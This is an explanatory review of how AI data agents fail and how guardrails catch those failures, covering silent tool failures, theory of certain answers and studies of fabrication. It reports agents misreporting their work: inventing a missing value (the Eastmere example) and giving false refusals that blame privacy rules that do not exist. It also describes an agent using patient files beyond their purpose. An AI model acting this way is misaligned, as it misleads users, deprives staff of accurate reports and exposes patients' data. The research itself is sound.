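# Reliability and guardrails for AI agents that gather and combine data

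## What data agents do and how they go wrong

A data agent is an AI system that finds, queries, combines and reports on data over several steps. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and can call tools such as search engines, databases and programs that run code. A person describes what they need in ordinary language. The agent writes a query or opens a web page, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Companies use data agents to query their sales and payroll tables, and scientists have begun to use them to search archives and draft analyses.

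Much of the worry about data agents concerns silent failures, where the output looks plausible and no error appears, but the result is wrong or relies on data the agent should not have used. Researchers have proposed many guardrails, which are checks or limits meant to prevent or catch failures. They can sit outside the model or in its instructions.

*Data Agent* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an early description of a data agent as one that perceives which data and tools exist, plans a sequence of steps, calls tools and keeps a memory of earlier work. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy, uses a simpler definition based only on the agent's task, which is to query, retrieve, transform, join, summarise and act on data.

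### One task from request to report

The following example is invented, including its places and figures. A hospital analyst wants to publish a table of waiting times for a first specialist appointment in 50 cities, and asks a data agent to compile it. The agent is allowed to use public websites and the hospital's internal records.

The agent first has to find sources. The analyst named no cities, so it searches the web and keeps the first 50 for which it finds a figure. Most are large, rich cities whose hospitals run public dashboards in English. The sample leaves out cities that publish only a scanned document or nothing at all, and waits there may well be longer.

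Next the agent fetches the pages and files, but it may receive only part of the data. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a query that matches 343 rows, where the database returns a first page of 100. An agent that counts only the rows it received will report 100. A hospital site that lists 20 departments per page can cause the same error.

In the next step, extraction, the agent pulls the waiting time from each page. For one city, Eastmere, the website's data service returns a success status but leaves the waiting-time field empty. The agent writes 41 days, a figure similar to those of neighbouring cities.

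The agent must now combine what it has into one consistent dataset, which is data integration. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, divide the work into four steps:

- Schema matching aligns the columns, so that "median wait" on one site and "time to first visit" on another end up together.
- Value normalisation puts entries into a common form, here weeks into days.
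- Entity matching, also known as record linkage, decides which records describe the same thing. "St Anne's" and "Saint Anne University Clinic" may or may not be one hospital.
- Data fusion resolves conflicts, as when the city reports 38 days for St Anne's and the ministry reports 52.

No public figure exists for the analyst's own hospital. The agent works under the analyst's login, which also gives access to the patient files, so it reads several thousand referral records and computes an average. The hospital collected those records to treat people. The agent then ranks the cities, writes a paragraph about the pattern and delivers a clean table with 50 rows.

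On average, language models do the integration steps about as well as trained people. Steiner and Bizer had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, configure pipelines for data on video games, companies and music, and compared them with pipelines that graduate students had built. Both got all 67 column correspondences right. For entity matching, software trained on the model's labels reached an average F1 of 0.937, against 0.916 with the students' labels (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches). The model did less well at fusion, where its pipeline got 77.3% of values right when it chose its rules using answers the model had looked up on the web, and 81.6% when it used answers checked by people. Most of that gap came from the company data, where the model supplied current revenues and headquarters for records that described an earlier date. The fusion tests covered only 15 to 23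 items per collection, so small differences mean little, and the public datasets may have been in the model's training data. Still, the model's work cost about $9 per collection and replaced at least 19 hours of human work.

The remaining errors were easy to miss. Conversion code that used no language model accepted an album length of 2,000 minutes, though the figure was probably in seconds. The pipeline also had no step that rechecked earlier ones. If the hospital agent read a column of weeks as days, that city's waits would appear seven times shorter, and the city would probably top the ranking.

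### What a person stops seeing

The chance that someone notices an error depends partly on how much of the work a person still does. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed six levels of autonomy, modelled on car engineers' scale for self-driving. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned the scale into a tutorial for database researchers. The last column of the table below applies the scale to the waiting-times task.

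| Level | The agent's part | The person's part | What the analyst still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, none | None | Does everything | Every page, record and calculation |
| L1, assistance | Answers questions, suggests queries or code | Runs and checks each suggestion | Every source, including Eastmere's empty field |
| L2, partial | Runs tools within a sequence of steps that people designed | Designs and manages the sequence | The result of each step, but not every query |
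| L3, conditional | Designs and runs the whole sequence | Supervises | The plan and the finished table |
| L4, high | Finds its own tasks and carries them out | Receives results | A table that nobody asked for |
| L5, full | Invents new methods | None | Perhaps nothing |

Lahjouji and Colaco describe the same loss as a privacy problem. A simple interface issues one query, which the user could read. A more autonomous agent writes its own queries, chooses which sources to join and retrieves more data than it shows the user. An analyst who sees 50 rows cannot tell that one of them draws on several thousand patient files.

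Steiner and Bizer's pipeline seems to belong at L2, because the model produced every mapping and label but people set the order of the steps. Zhu and colleagues found no system that fully reached L3, though they said some were approaching it, including products from Google and Snowflake. In early 2026, Luo and colleagues called L4 and L5 speculative. Agents have improved quickly since, so these assessments may already be out of date.

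A high autonomy level does not show that an agent works well, because an organisation can leave an unreliable agent unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without the user, from capability, how well it performs on tests. It also lists rival scales, which grade autonomy by the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Luo and colleagues blur the distinction between autonomy and capability somewhat, because their L4 requires an agent to be reliable as well as unsupervised.

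Researchers also dispute whether "data agent" names a real category. Zhu and colleagues, who raise the possibility of "overstated hype" in their subtitle, complain that vendors and researchers use the term for anything from a chatbot that writes one database query to a supposed automatic data scientist. Users then trust the weaker systems too much, and after a failure it is unclear who should answer for it. They propose keeping the term but dividing it into grades. Luo and colleagues defend a separate category, arguing that general-purpose agents receive small, clean inputs and make mistakes that stay within one answer, while data agents face large, messy stores and make mistakes that spread into everything downstream. This contrast looks too sharp, because a general coding agent with a database password can do everything in the hospital example, and Zhang cites evidence that early errors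 cascade in agents of many kinds. Lahjouji and Colaco avoid the dispute, since their claims require only that some systems query, retrieve and remember sensitive data, whatever people call them. Their position is safer, and defining data agents by task is enough for studying their failures.

### Five failures that look alike

The 41-day wait that the agent reported for Eastmere is a fabrication because it did not come from the data the agent obtained. It would still be a fabrication if the true wait happened to be 41 days. Invented sources and results are fabrications too. Fabrications can be detected by comparing the table with what the tools returned.

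Checking an agent's output against its source doesn't catch errors that were already in the source. If another city's website still shows a figure from 2019, for example, the agent can copy it faithfully and still be wrong. Zhang points out that real databases are full of stale, duplicated and mistaken entries, that models now extract many of the stored "facts" from text, and that models working on defective tables rarely flag the defect. Finding these errors requires a second source or direct observation.

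An intent gap occurs when the agent runs a different operation from the one the user meant, even if the sources and arithmetic are correct. For example, an analyst might want the time from referral to appointment, but the agent averages how long people still on the waiting list have waited so far. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from climate research. An automated pipeline subtracted a reconstruction of past weather from a model's projection of the future and presented the difference as climate change. Both datasets were correct, but the difference also included the model's systematic bias, which is why climate scientists instead subtract the same model's simulation of the past. A reviewer caught the error, which no software had detected. Zhang argues that no mechanism inside a data system can close the intent gap, because the system doesn't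 contain what the user meant.

Bias is harder to trace to a single cell. The agent chose cities by how easy their data were to find, so even if all 50 figures were accurate, the table would still mislead anyone who took it to represent cities in general. Checking rows one by one won't reveal this, so someone has to compare the set of sources with the population it should represent.

The average from the patient files may be the most accurate number in the table, but the files were not intended for this use. Data-protection law has a rule of purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Ordinary access control would not have prevented this, because the analyst's login was valid. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task needs. They also draw on contextual integrity, the view that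 a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. A family doctor can properly send a referral letter to a specialist, but that does not make it acceptable to use the letter to compile a league table.

The categories can overlap. In one session that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited, an agent lost access to a high-resolution climate simulation, substituted another and logged the change. The log was accurate, but the substitution changed what the collection of simulations represented. Similarly, if the hospital agent could not get a city's data and used the regional average instead, the table would be weaker even if the agent marked the cell, and the value would be a fabrication if it did not.

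### When a tool fails without saying so

Fabrication often begins with a failed tool call, and the form of the failure matters a great deal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) call a failure signalled when the tool reports that the call did not succeed, as with a server error or a timeout. In an unsignalled failure, the tool reports success but returns nothing usable. They test six kinds of unsignalled failure: a corrupted value, a blacked-out value, an outdated value, a cut-off value, a missing field and an empty result. Eastmere's website returned an empty result.

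In their example, an agent requests a bank balance and the tool returns "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". An honest agent says that the account service returned something unreadable. A fabricating agent gives a made-up balance of $4,182.30, or passes on "#Zx!!" as if it were the balance. An agent can also mislead while declining, by saying that it has no access to account balances when it does. Sethi and colleagues found that whether the tool signalled its failure explained almost all of the variation in how often models misreported. Similarly, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that the type of fault mattered more than the choice of model, with partial data leading to fabrication and flat denials to honest failure. When a tool does not signal a failure, the model has to infer that something went wrong, and if it does not, the whole task fails silently.

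### Where guardrails act

Some guardrails apply to the data. Kuznetsov and colleagues want Earth-science datasets to include machine-readable descriptions of their units, known defects, history and valid comparisons, so that an agent doesn't have to guess what an expert would know. The history is a form of provenance, the record of where a value came from and each change made to it. A label limiting the use of patient files to treatment would have helped the hospital if software had enforced it.

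Other guardrails act on the tools. A tool can reject a faulty plan before it runs, offer only operations that experts have validated, or state the limits of its results, such as "20 of 60 departments". It can also return an error when a field is empty instead of failing silently. Zhang's general rule is to put each check where the relevant facts are. For example, no model can reconstruct a total that the database never reported.

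The easiest way to intervene is to change the model's instructions. Sethi and colleagues, for instance, add a sentence that requires the model to declare whether retrieval succeeded before it answers. But an instruction only works if the model follows it, and Zhang warns that conditions will be ignored if they aren't enforced.

A check on the output could compare every number in the finished table with the log of tool results and hold back any without a source. This would stop Eastmere's figure of 41 days, but not the figure from 2019, the skewed list of cities or the average from the patient files.

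The remaining check is a human reviewer, who can say what "waiting time" was supposed to mean and whether the hospital would approve of the use of its records. But reviewers are few, and they see less of the work as agents become more autonomous. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand analyses without anyone checking. They argue for combining better data, restricted tools and several layers of validation, which seems right because the five failures are detected in such different ways.

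Some guardrails make an agent abstain, that is, decline to answer or say that the data do not settle the question. An agent that always abstained would never state a falsehood, so a low rate of unsupported claims does not show that an agent is useful. For example, a table with 12 trustworthy rows and 38 blanks may or may not be worth having. Zhang therefore asks for two further figures: coverage, the share of requests for which the system releases an answer, and the share of released answers that carry a valid certificate for what they assert.

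### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, for example that a check will always catch a particular kind of error. It does not show how often errors occur in real use, and a guarantee no longer holds if one of its assumptions fails. Some guarantees apply to a single answer, while statistical guarantees limit the error rate over many requests without ensuring that any particular answer is correct. Zhang regards confusing the two as a common source of exaggerated claims.

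Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate causes. Sethi and colleagues forced a tool call, used fictional records so that the model could not know the answer, and varied the failure and the prompt. This design supports a causal claim about signals, but it does not measure how often an agent in real use encounters an empty field. Trials of guardrails can also isolate causes but do not measure how often failures occur in real use, and their results mean little unless coverage is also reported.

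Observations of systems in use and surveys of the people who run them reflect practice more closely, but they are weak on silent failures because users cannot report errors they never noticed. Audits are better at finding these failures. Kuznetsov and colleagues reviewed sessions of four agent systems that their own group operates and catalogued 28 incidents, some of which had raised no error. However, four systems from one research group cannot represent the field.

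Incident reports show that a failure mechanism is real and how it unfolded. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and states explicitly that they cannot yield failure rates. The registry does not count the agents that ran without trouble. It also lacks comparable systems with and without a given safeguard, so it cannot show whether the safeguard works. An error that nobody noticed, such as a wrong waiting time, would not appear in it.

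## Theory of what can and cannot be guaranteed

A statement such as "343 accounts were reachable" makes several assertions, any of which can be false while the others are true. Zhang counts nine and calls them obligations. In Zhang's full example, someone asks how many accounts could be reached from account *a* in March, according to the records as they stood on March 1. An account is reachable if a chain of contacts connects it to *a*. The database finds 343 accounts, returns the first 100 and reports the total. On March 10 someone corrects an error in the data, and the saved answer later goes into a fraud report.

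| Obligation | What has to hold in the example | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent fidelity | "During March" meant when the contacts happened, not when someone recorded them | The user |
| Admissibility | The query is well formed, and account *a* and every field it names exist | A deterministic checker |
| Execution correctness | The database computed the answer from the records as of March 1 | The data system |
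| Evidence | The result states that it holds 100 rows out of exactly 343 | The data system |
| Claim faithfulness | The agent's sentence follows from the result | A deterministic checker |
| Risk-controlled selectivity | The agent asks or abstains when too much is uncertain | The model, using facts from the data system |
| Temporal validity | The system flags the saved answer after the March 10 correction | The data system, if it kept the history |
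| Interaction stability | The question "are you sure it isn't 100?" does not change the answer | The model, using facts from the data system |
| Effect and release safety | The agent files the report once, and only authorised people see it | The data system and a checker |

A deterministic checker is an ordinary program that always gives the same verdict on the same input. Zhang does not assign the last obligation to a component, so its entry is based on the controls proposed for that obligation.

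To determine whether a saved answer is still valid, a system needs a record of everything the answer depended on, including the absence of other rows. Checking whether the March 10 correction changed any of the saved rows is not enough, because the correction could add a 344th account, which appears in none of them.

Zhang distinguishes five ways to meet an obligation. A restricted query language can make an error impossible to write. A checker can verify a property of one answer. A statistical method can limit how often a property fails. Monitoring can detect violations afterwards at a measured rate. A person can confirm that something is right. The agent can also weaken its claim, for example from "343 accounts" to "at least 100 accounts", or abstain and make no claim about the answer.

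A system that labeled every answer "uncertified" would have complete coverage but certify nothing, so it would be as sound, and as useless, as one that always abstained. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses the theory of computation to study this tension between soundness and usefulness. It examines how large a set of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer if it avoids errors by abstaining.

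### What 100 rows can prove

Zhang's test for claim faithfulness comes from database theory. A database with missing information is compatible with many possible complete databases. A "certain answer" is one that is true in all of them.

The same idea applies to a query result that arrives in part. Call the delivered rows R and the complete result S. The agent has R and the exact row count of S, which is 343. S contains every row in R, but the other 243 rows are missing, so many versions of S are possible. A checker certifies a claim that holds in every possible version and refutes one that holds in none.

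The checker certifies "343 accounts were reachable" because it is true in every version, and refutes "100 accounts were reachable" because it is false in every version. Each of the 100 delivered accounts is certainly reachable. But the checker neither certifies nor refutes "no account in Ohio was reachable", even if none of the delivered accounts is in Ohio, because one of the missing rows might be for an Ohio account.

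Now suppose the agent filters the 100 delivered rows further, say for accounts opened this year, and finds 12. Any number of the 243 missing rows could also pass the filter, so the certain answer is the range from 12 to 255 (12 + 243). An agent that reports 12 is right only if none of the missing rows pass. If the 100 rows were a random sample, about 41 would be a reasonable estimate. But databases often return rows in some order, such as by account number, so the first page may be nothing like a random sample.

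Other calculations follow similar rules. The largest value on the page is a lower limit for the true maximum. If no amount is negative, the true total is at least the page's total. It has an upper limit only if the database declares a maximum for each row. These ranges can be very wide. Suppose a hospital site returns data for 20 of its 60 departments, their waits average 30 days, and no department can report more than 180 days. The average over all 60 departments could be anywhere from 10 to 130 days.

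Missing rows do not always change a query's answer, though. The doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) calls a query complete when the available data give the same answer as the full data would. If the hospital site sorts departments from longest wait to shortest, the first 20 rows are enough to identify the ten longest waits with certainty.

Ordinary database software does not reason this way automatically. SQL, the standard query language, marks missing values as "null". *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020), reviewing earlier work, reports that SQL's treatment of nulls is neither sound nor complete for certain answers, meaning that SQL can return answers that are not certain and omit answers that are. Some methods that compute certain answers make queries intractable, so practical systems have to approximate.

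Certain answers describe only the database, so if nobody recorded a contact between two accounts, the checker will still certify 343. The checker must also be able to interpret the claim. It can handle counts and maximums, but a claim that one thing caused another is much harder to test against rows. Zhang suggests generating every number in the displayed text from a checked claim and marking the remaining prose as uncertified.

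### Whether models have to invent facts

A certain-answer check would have stopped the agent from reporting 41 days for Eastmere, because an empty field is compatible with any wait. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) partly explains why a model would write 41 in the first place. It proves that a model that predicts text well will generate some false statements, or hallucinations, even if everything in its training data was true.

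The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and Vempala's example is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur in the text it learned from. Some fraction of the facts in new text will be missing from the training data, so a calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. A good estimate of this fraction, due to Alan Turing, is the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. But the model cannot distinguish unseen true statements from unseen false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so most of this probability goes to falsehoods.

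For at least 99% of possible training sets, the simplest version of the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and the training set is large. If half of the lunch facts appear only once, about half of the lunch statements a calibrated model generates would be wrong.

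The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that they contain no errors and at most one fact each, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that true facts are rare among plausible statements, and that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Real training data contains errors, so a real model would probably do worse. The bound weakens or disappears without the assumption about unseen statements, which is why Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic. They also see no statistical need for models to invent publications, since most references appear many times in training data.

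Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They stress that hallucination is not inevitable for every system. A program could avoid it by using a calculator and a database of answers and replying "I don't know" to everything else, although it would not be calibrated.

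Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that under the same assumptions about rare and indistinguishable truths, a model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability. This remains true with more training data, as long as the model keeps producing such statements.

These theorems concern facts that a model recalls, not facts that it looks up. Much of what data agents report is newer than the model's training data, but they can look it up. An agent that has just read "38 days" on a hospital's website has a reason to prefer 38 to 41, so the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true no longer holds. Kalai and Vempala say that their analysis justifies consulting a database of facts. They also see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate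 about a document it has been given, since software could compare the output with the document and remove what does not match.

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for looking facts up. It proves that a model's size limits how many facts it can store internally, while a model that uses tools has no such limit. Models with tools also did better in its controlled experiments.

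This reply seems right, but it shows only that fabrication is avoidable. Kalai and Vempala note that models also add facts that are missing from a source document, even when told to use only that document. A lookup can also fail. If Eastmere's website returns an empty field, the agent has to recall a number, guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers models that search, and it seems most relevant when a lookup fails.

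They also explain why a model might guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model that is right with probability p expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering. This is positive only if p is above 90%, so the model should abstain when p is lower.

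### How errors build up over many steps

Looking things up reduces the need to recall facts, but it takes more steps. If an agent needs 50 steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The chance falls below half at 69 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 95%, and it falls below half at 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small improvements in step accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

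The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. Suppose each of the 50 steps fails in exactly 1% of runs, but the failures can be related in any way. If no two failures occur in the same run, half of all runs contain one, and only 50% succeed. If all the failures occur in the same few runs, 99% succeed. The true figure could be anywhere in between, and the 60% from assuming independence is near the pessimistic end. The success rate could fall below 50% only if the failure rate of the steps rose during long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that perform long tasks, finds real results both above and below what the simple formula predicts.

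*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that assuming tasks fail independently was much too pessimistic. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 tasks on simulated web services, and on the same tasks one at a time. Multiplying the single-task pass rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed. The models completed 74.4%, excluding groups of chains that no model passed. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which counted only a chain's last task and the earlier results that mattered later. But models that did well early in a chain also tended to do well later, so failures were concentrated in fewer runs.

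In 77% of the failed chains, the model left the simulated service in the correct state but then gave a final answer that the grader rejected. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the services, so the percentage may not generalise. Still, the cases show that a log of correct steps does not guarantee a correct report.

Assuming that errors are independent can also be too optimistic, because one mistake often makes later ones more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software-engineering agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents that operate a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was correct, the software-engineering agents would make about 2.4 errors in 50 steps, compared with 1.5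 if the error rate were always 3.0%.

Some of this difference may arise because every step is more likely to fail on hard tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that gives better evidence that errors cause further errors. The experimenters gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate afterwards.

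Wang and colleagues use a small model to show why recovery matters. In the model, a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to a clean state, about 60% avoid failure. The rates are illustrative, but the results suggest that catching errors may matter as much as preventing them.

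Agents seem to miss many opportunities to recover. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains no successful runs, so the study cannot show how often agents recover.

### How guarantees combine

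Some guarantees hold even when faults are not independent. Suppose an agent misinterprets at most 2% of requests and makes an unsupported claim in at most 3% of answers. Then at most 5% of answers have either fault, however the two are related. If both faults tend to affect the same answers, the true figure will be lower. Zhang uses this rule for a pipeline in which one model plans a query, the database runs it and a model describes the result. If the database is trustworthy, it adds no error.

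A series of deterministic checks will not accept a bad answer if each check never accepts one, even if each sometimes rejects a good answer. However, every added check can reduce coverage by rejecting more good answers.

A guarantee over all requests can become much weaker once a system chooses which answers to release. Suppose a method limits errors to 5% of all requests, and the system releases answers to only 40%. Out of 1,000 requests, there could be 50 errors and 400 released answers. Nothing in the guarantee prevents all 50 errors from being among the 400, which would be an error rate of 12.5%. In general:

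error rate among released answers ≤ error rate over all requests ÷ coverage

At 10% coverage, the limit rises to 50%. A good release policy should do better than this, because it is meant to hold back the answers most likely to be wrong, but proving that it does requires a guarantee calculated specifically for released answers, which the 5% guarantee is not.

Statistical methods can provide a guarantee, but they need labelled examples that resemble the requests the system will receive. If the data or the users change, the guarantee may no longer hold. It also depends on the labels being correct. Some guarantees limit only how often a cheap model disagrees with an expensive one, so answers can still be wrong when the expensive model is wrong. Zhang cites a test on database queries in which expert review found more errors than the guarantee allowed.

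The effect of an error, even when its size is limited, depends on what the agent does with the number next. If two waiting times are accurate to within 3 days and 2 days, their sum is accurate to within 5 days. But if the agent ranks cities by waiting time, a one-day error could change which city comes first.

### How far the framework goes

The intent gap is the clearest limit on Zhang's framework. Suppose two users type the same request about March, but one means contacts that happened in March and the other means contacts that were recorded in March. The agent runs the same query and returns the same result for both. A check that uses only the request, the query and the database must give both users the same verdict, so it will be wrong for one of them. A more capable model can make a better guess, but it can't verify the answer without information about which meaning the user intended.

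Organisations can put some of the user's meaning inside the system by defining their terms in writing. Zhang cites a study, limited to one dataset, in which a short document defining business measures raised the accuracy of generated database queries by 17 to 23 percentage points. But someone still has to confirm that the standard definition is what a particular user wanted.

Zhang suggests that an agent could run several plausible interpretations and ask the user only if the results differ. This would avoid many unnecessary questions, but it would miss any interpretation that the agent did not consider. Experimental evidence also suggests that agents often assume one interpretation without telling the user. Zhang hypothesizes that intent will become the main source of failure once better systems have removed the others.

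Every guarantee also depends on certain components working correctly. If the software between the agent and the database reports "exactly 343" when 343 is only an estimate, the checker will certify a false claim. Cryptographic proofs can show that a result is complete and correct for a particular version of a database, even if the server is untrustworthy, but not that the database itself is right. Extra checkers help only if they fail for different reasons, and Zhang cites evidence that models from different companies tend to make the same errors. Good evidence can also take a lot of computation to produce, because an exact total may require the database to read far beyond the first page.

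In the hospital example, claim faithfulness rules out the invented 41 days but not the skewed list of cities. Zhang proposes recording which population the agent assumed, which would at least help a reviewer notice the skew. Release safety would not have protected the patient files, because it requires only authorisation, which the analyst had.

Zhang's research agenda proposes eight checkpoints between the request and the answer, but Zhang has not built or measured a system that contains them. Many of the parts, such as transaction logs and provenance records, have existed for decades. It is unknown how much coverage they would leave when combined, or how much they would slow an agent down. The certain-answer reasoning seems the strongest part of the proposal, because it follows from stated facts about a result, whatever model the agent uses. The case for moving work out of the model is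 less settled. Zhang's clearest evidence that models read facts correctly and then act on them wrongly comes from customer-service, web, coding and simulated tasks, and Zhang says this evidence does not measure how common the problem is in data work.

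## Experiments on invented data

Sethi and colleagues studied what models do when they look up a value and the tool returns nothing usable. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, has 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, including ones for banking, staff records, stock control and medical results. Each question asks for one exact value that only a tool can supply, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. Eight types of tool failure occur equally often in every system.

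The model had to call the tool on its first turn and could call it again on the next two, but every call returned the same unusable reply. The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each answer alongside the tool's reply and gave it one of four labels. In the bank-balance example, where the tool returns "#Zx!!", saying that the tool's reply was unreadable is an honest report, and claiming to have no access to balances is an unfaithful refusal. Passing on "#Zx!!" with a warning is a hedged response. Presenting either "#Zx!!" or an invented figure such as $4,182.30 as the balance without a warning is a fabrication.

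Fabrications and unfaithful refusals together make up the dishonest rate. Hedging hardly ever happened, with one case in 5,111 responses.

The fabrication label covers both garbled values and believable ones. A user would probably notice a balance of "#Zx!!" but not one of $4,182.30. Sethi and colleagues do not report the two separately, so readers can't tell from their rates how often the model invented a believable number.

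### Whether the tool reports the failure

The main results cover 688 of the questions. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so "I have no access" was an accurate answer. The judge still tended to mark such answers as unfaithful refusals. A human annotator checked ten of these labels and confirmed none.

Sethi and colleagues wrote a prompt like those companies give their agents, with an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. Under this prompt, 14.10% of answers were dishonest (95% confidence interval about 8% to 21%), and nearly all of these were fabrications. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The table breaks down the 14.10% by type of failure, with 86 questions in each row.

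| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The model did worst when the result contained something unusable in place of the answer. Empty results like Eastmere's caused fewer errors, but those errors add up over a long table. If the results for ten of the 50 cities were empty, and the agent had an independent 8.1% chance of misreporting each one, it would misreport at least one 57% of the time.

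Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, which supply a prompt and the code that runs the tools. The dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt had the strongest wording requiring a final answer. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a simpler set-up and a wider set of questions, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the 14.10%. Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

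The tools were simulated, and most of the results come from a single model that is no longer current. The company-style prompt also raised fabrication rates in three other models, all small or open-weight, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The judge belonged to the same model family as the model it judged, and one person checked only 30 of its labels. Errors by the judge could plausibly explain the difference between 10% and 14%, but could hardly explain the difference between 0% and 45%.

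### False safety excuses

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) examined whether safety instructions make unfaithful refusals more common. Singh gave four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models) 30 routine office requests. The tools reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unknown code or only a record number. Unfaithful refusals were rare, making up at most 1.74% of in-scope answers.

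With a neutral prompt, one of 396 usable answers (0.25%) blamed a rule or limit that did not exist. After Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted or confidential information, 15 of 380 (3.95%) did so. One model, asked for a patient's allergy history, replied that privacy and security protocols prevented access, when the tool had returned nothing usable. Nine of the 15 cases involved the medical-records tool, and none involved financial or stock-control tools.

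False excuses could do a lot of harm in a hospital, because staff who read that a privacy rule blocked a record have no reason to report a broken data connection. Still, some of the 15 answers may have been cautious readings of a vague instruction, since a medical record could well count as restricted information.

Singh also reports that 56.6% of answers under the neutral prompt were fabrications, much more than Sethi and colleagues found. Singh's definition of fabrication explains much of the gap. It includes answering "no transactions found" when the tool returned an empty list with a success code, but a working database returns the same thing when no records match. An agent that accepts that reply may be wrong, but it has not made anything up in the ordinary sense.

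### A permitted way to fail

Sethi and colleagues also tested prompt changes to prevent misreporting. The most successful addition requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. It tells the model to choose FAILED if the tool returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape. With this addition, the dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model's behaviour improved on 92 questions and got worse on one.

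Two other changes introduced an instruction to verify the tool's reply but did not name a failure state. The rate was 4.51% when this instruction replaced the one to rely on tool output, and 6.54% when the two were used together. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a permitted alternative to answering. The status line provides one, whereas a model told only to verify the reply is still under instruction to answer when it finds the reply unusable.

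This explanation is plausible, but the winning prompt differed in other ways too. It listed most of the failures in the benchmark, and it made the model commit to a verdict before writing an answer. Either feature could have helped. A cleaner test would compare prompts that list the same failures and differ only in whether they name a failure state.

The status line worked less well in the frameworks. It cut the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09% under CrewAI's prompt on the half of the systems that Sethi and colleagues held back for testing. The rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% under LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% under smolagents'. Software can also read the line and hold back any answer marked FAILED. More than 99% of those answers were honest reports, while almost half of the answers that left the line out were fabrications. But every question in the benchmark came with an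 unusable reply, so the trial does not show how often the status line would lead a model to reject a good value.

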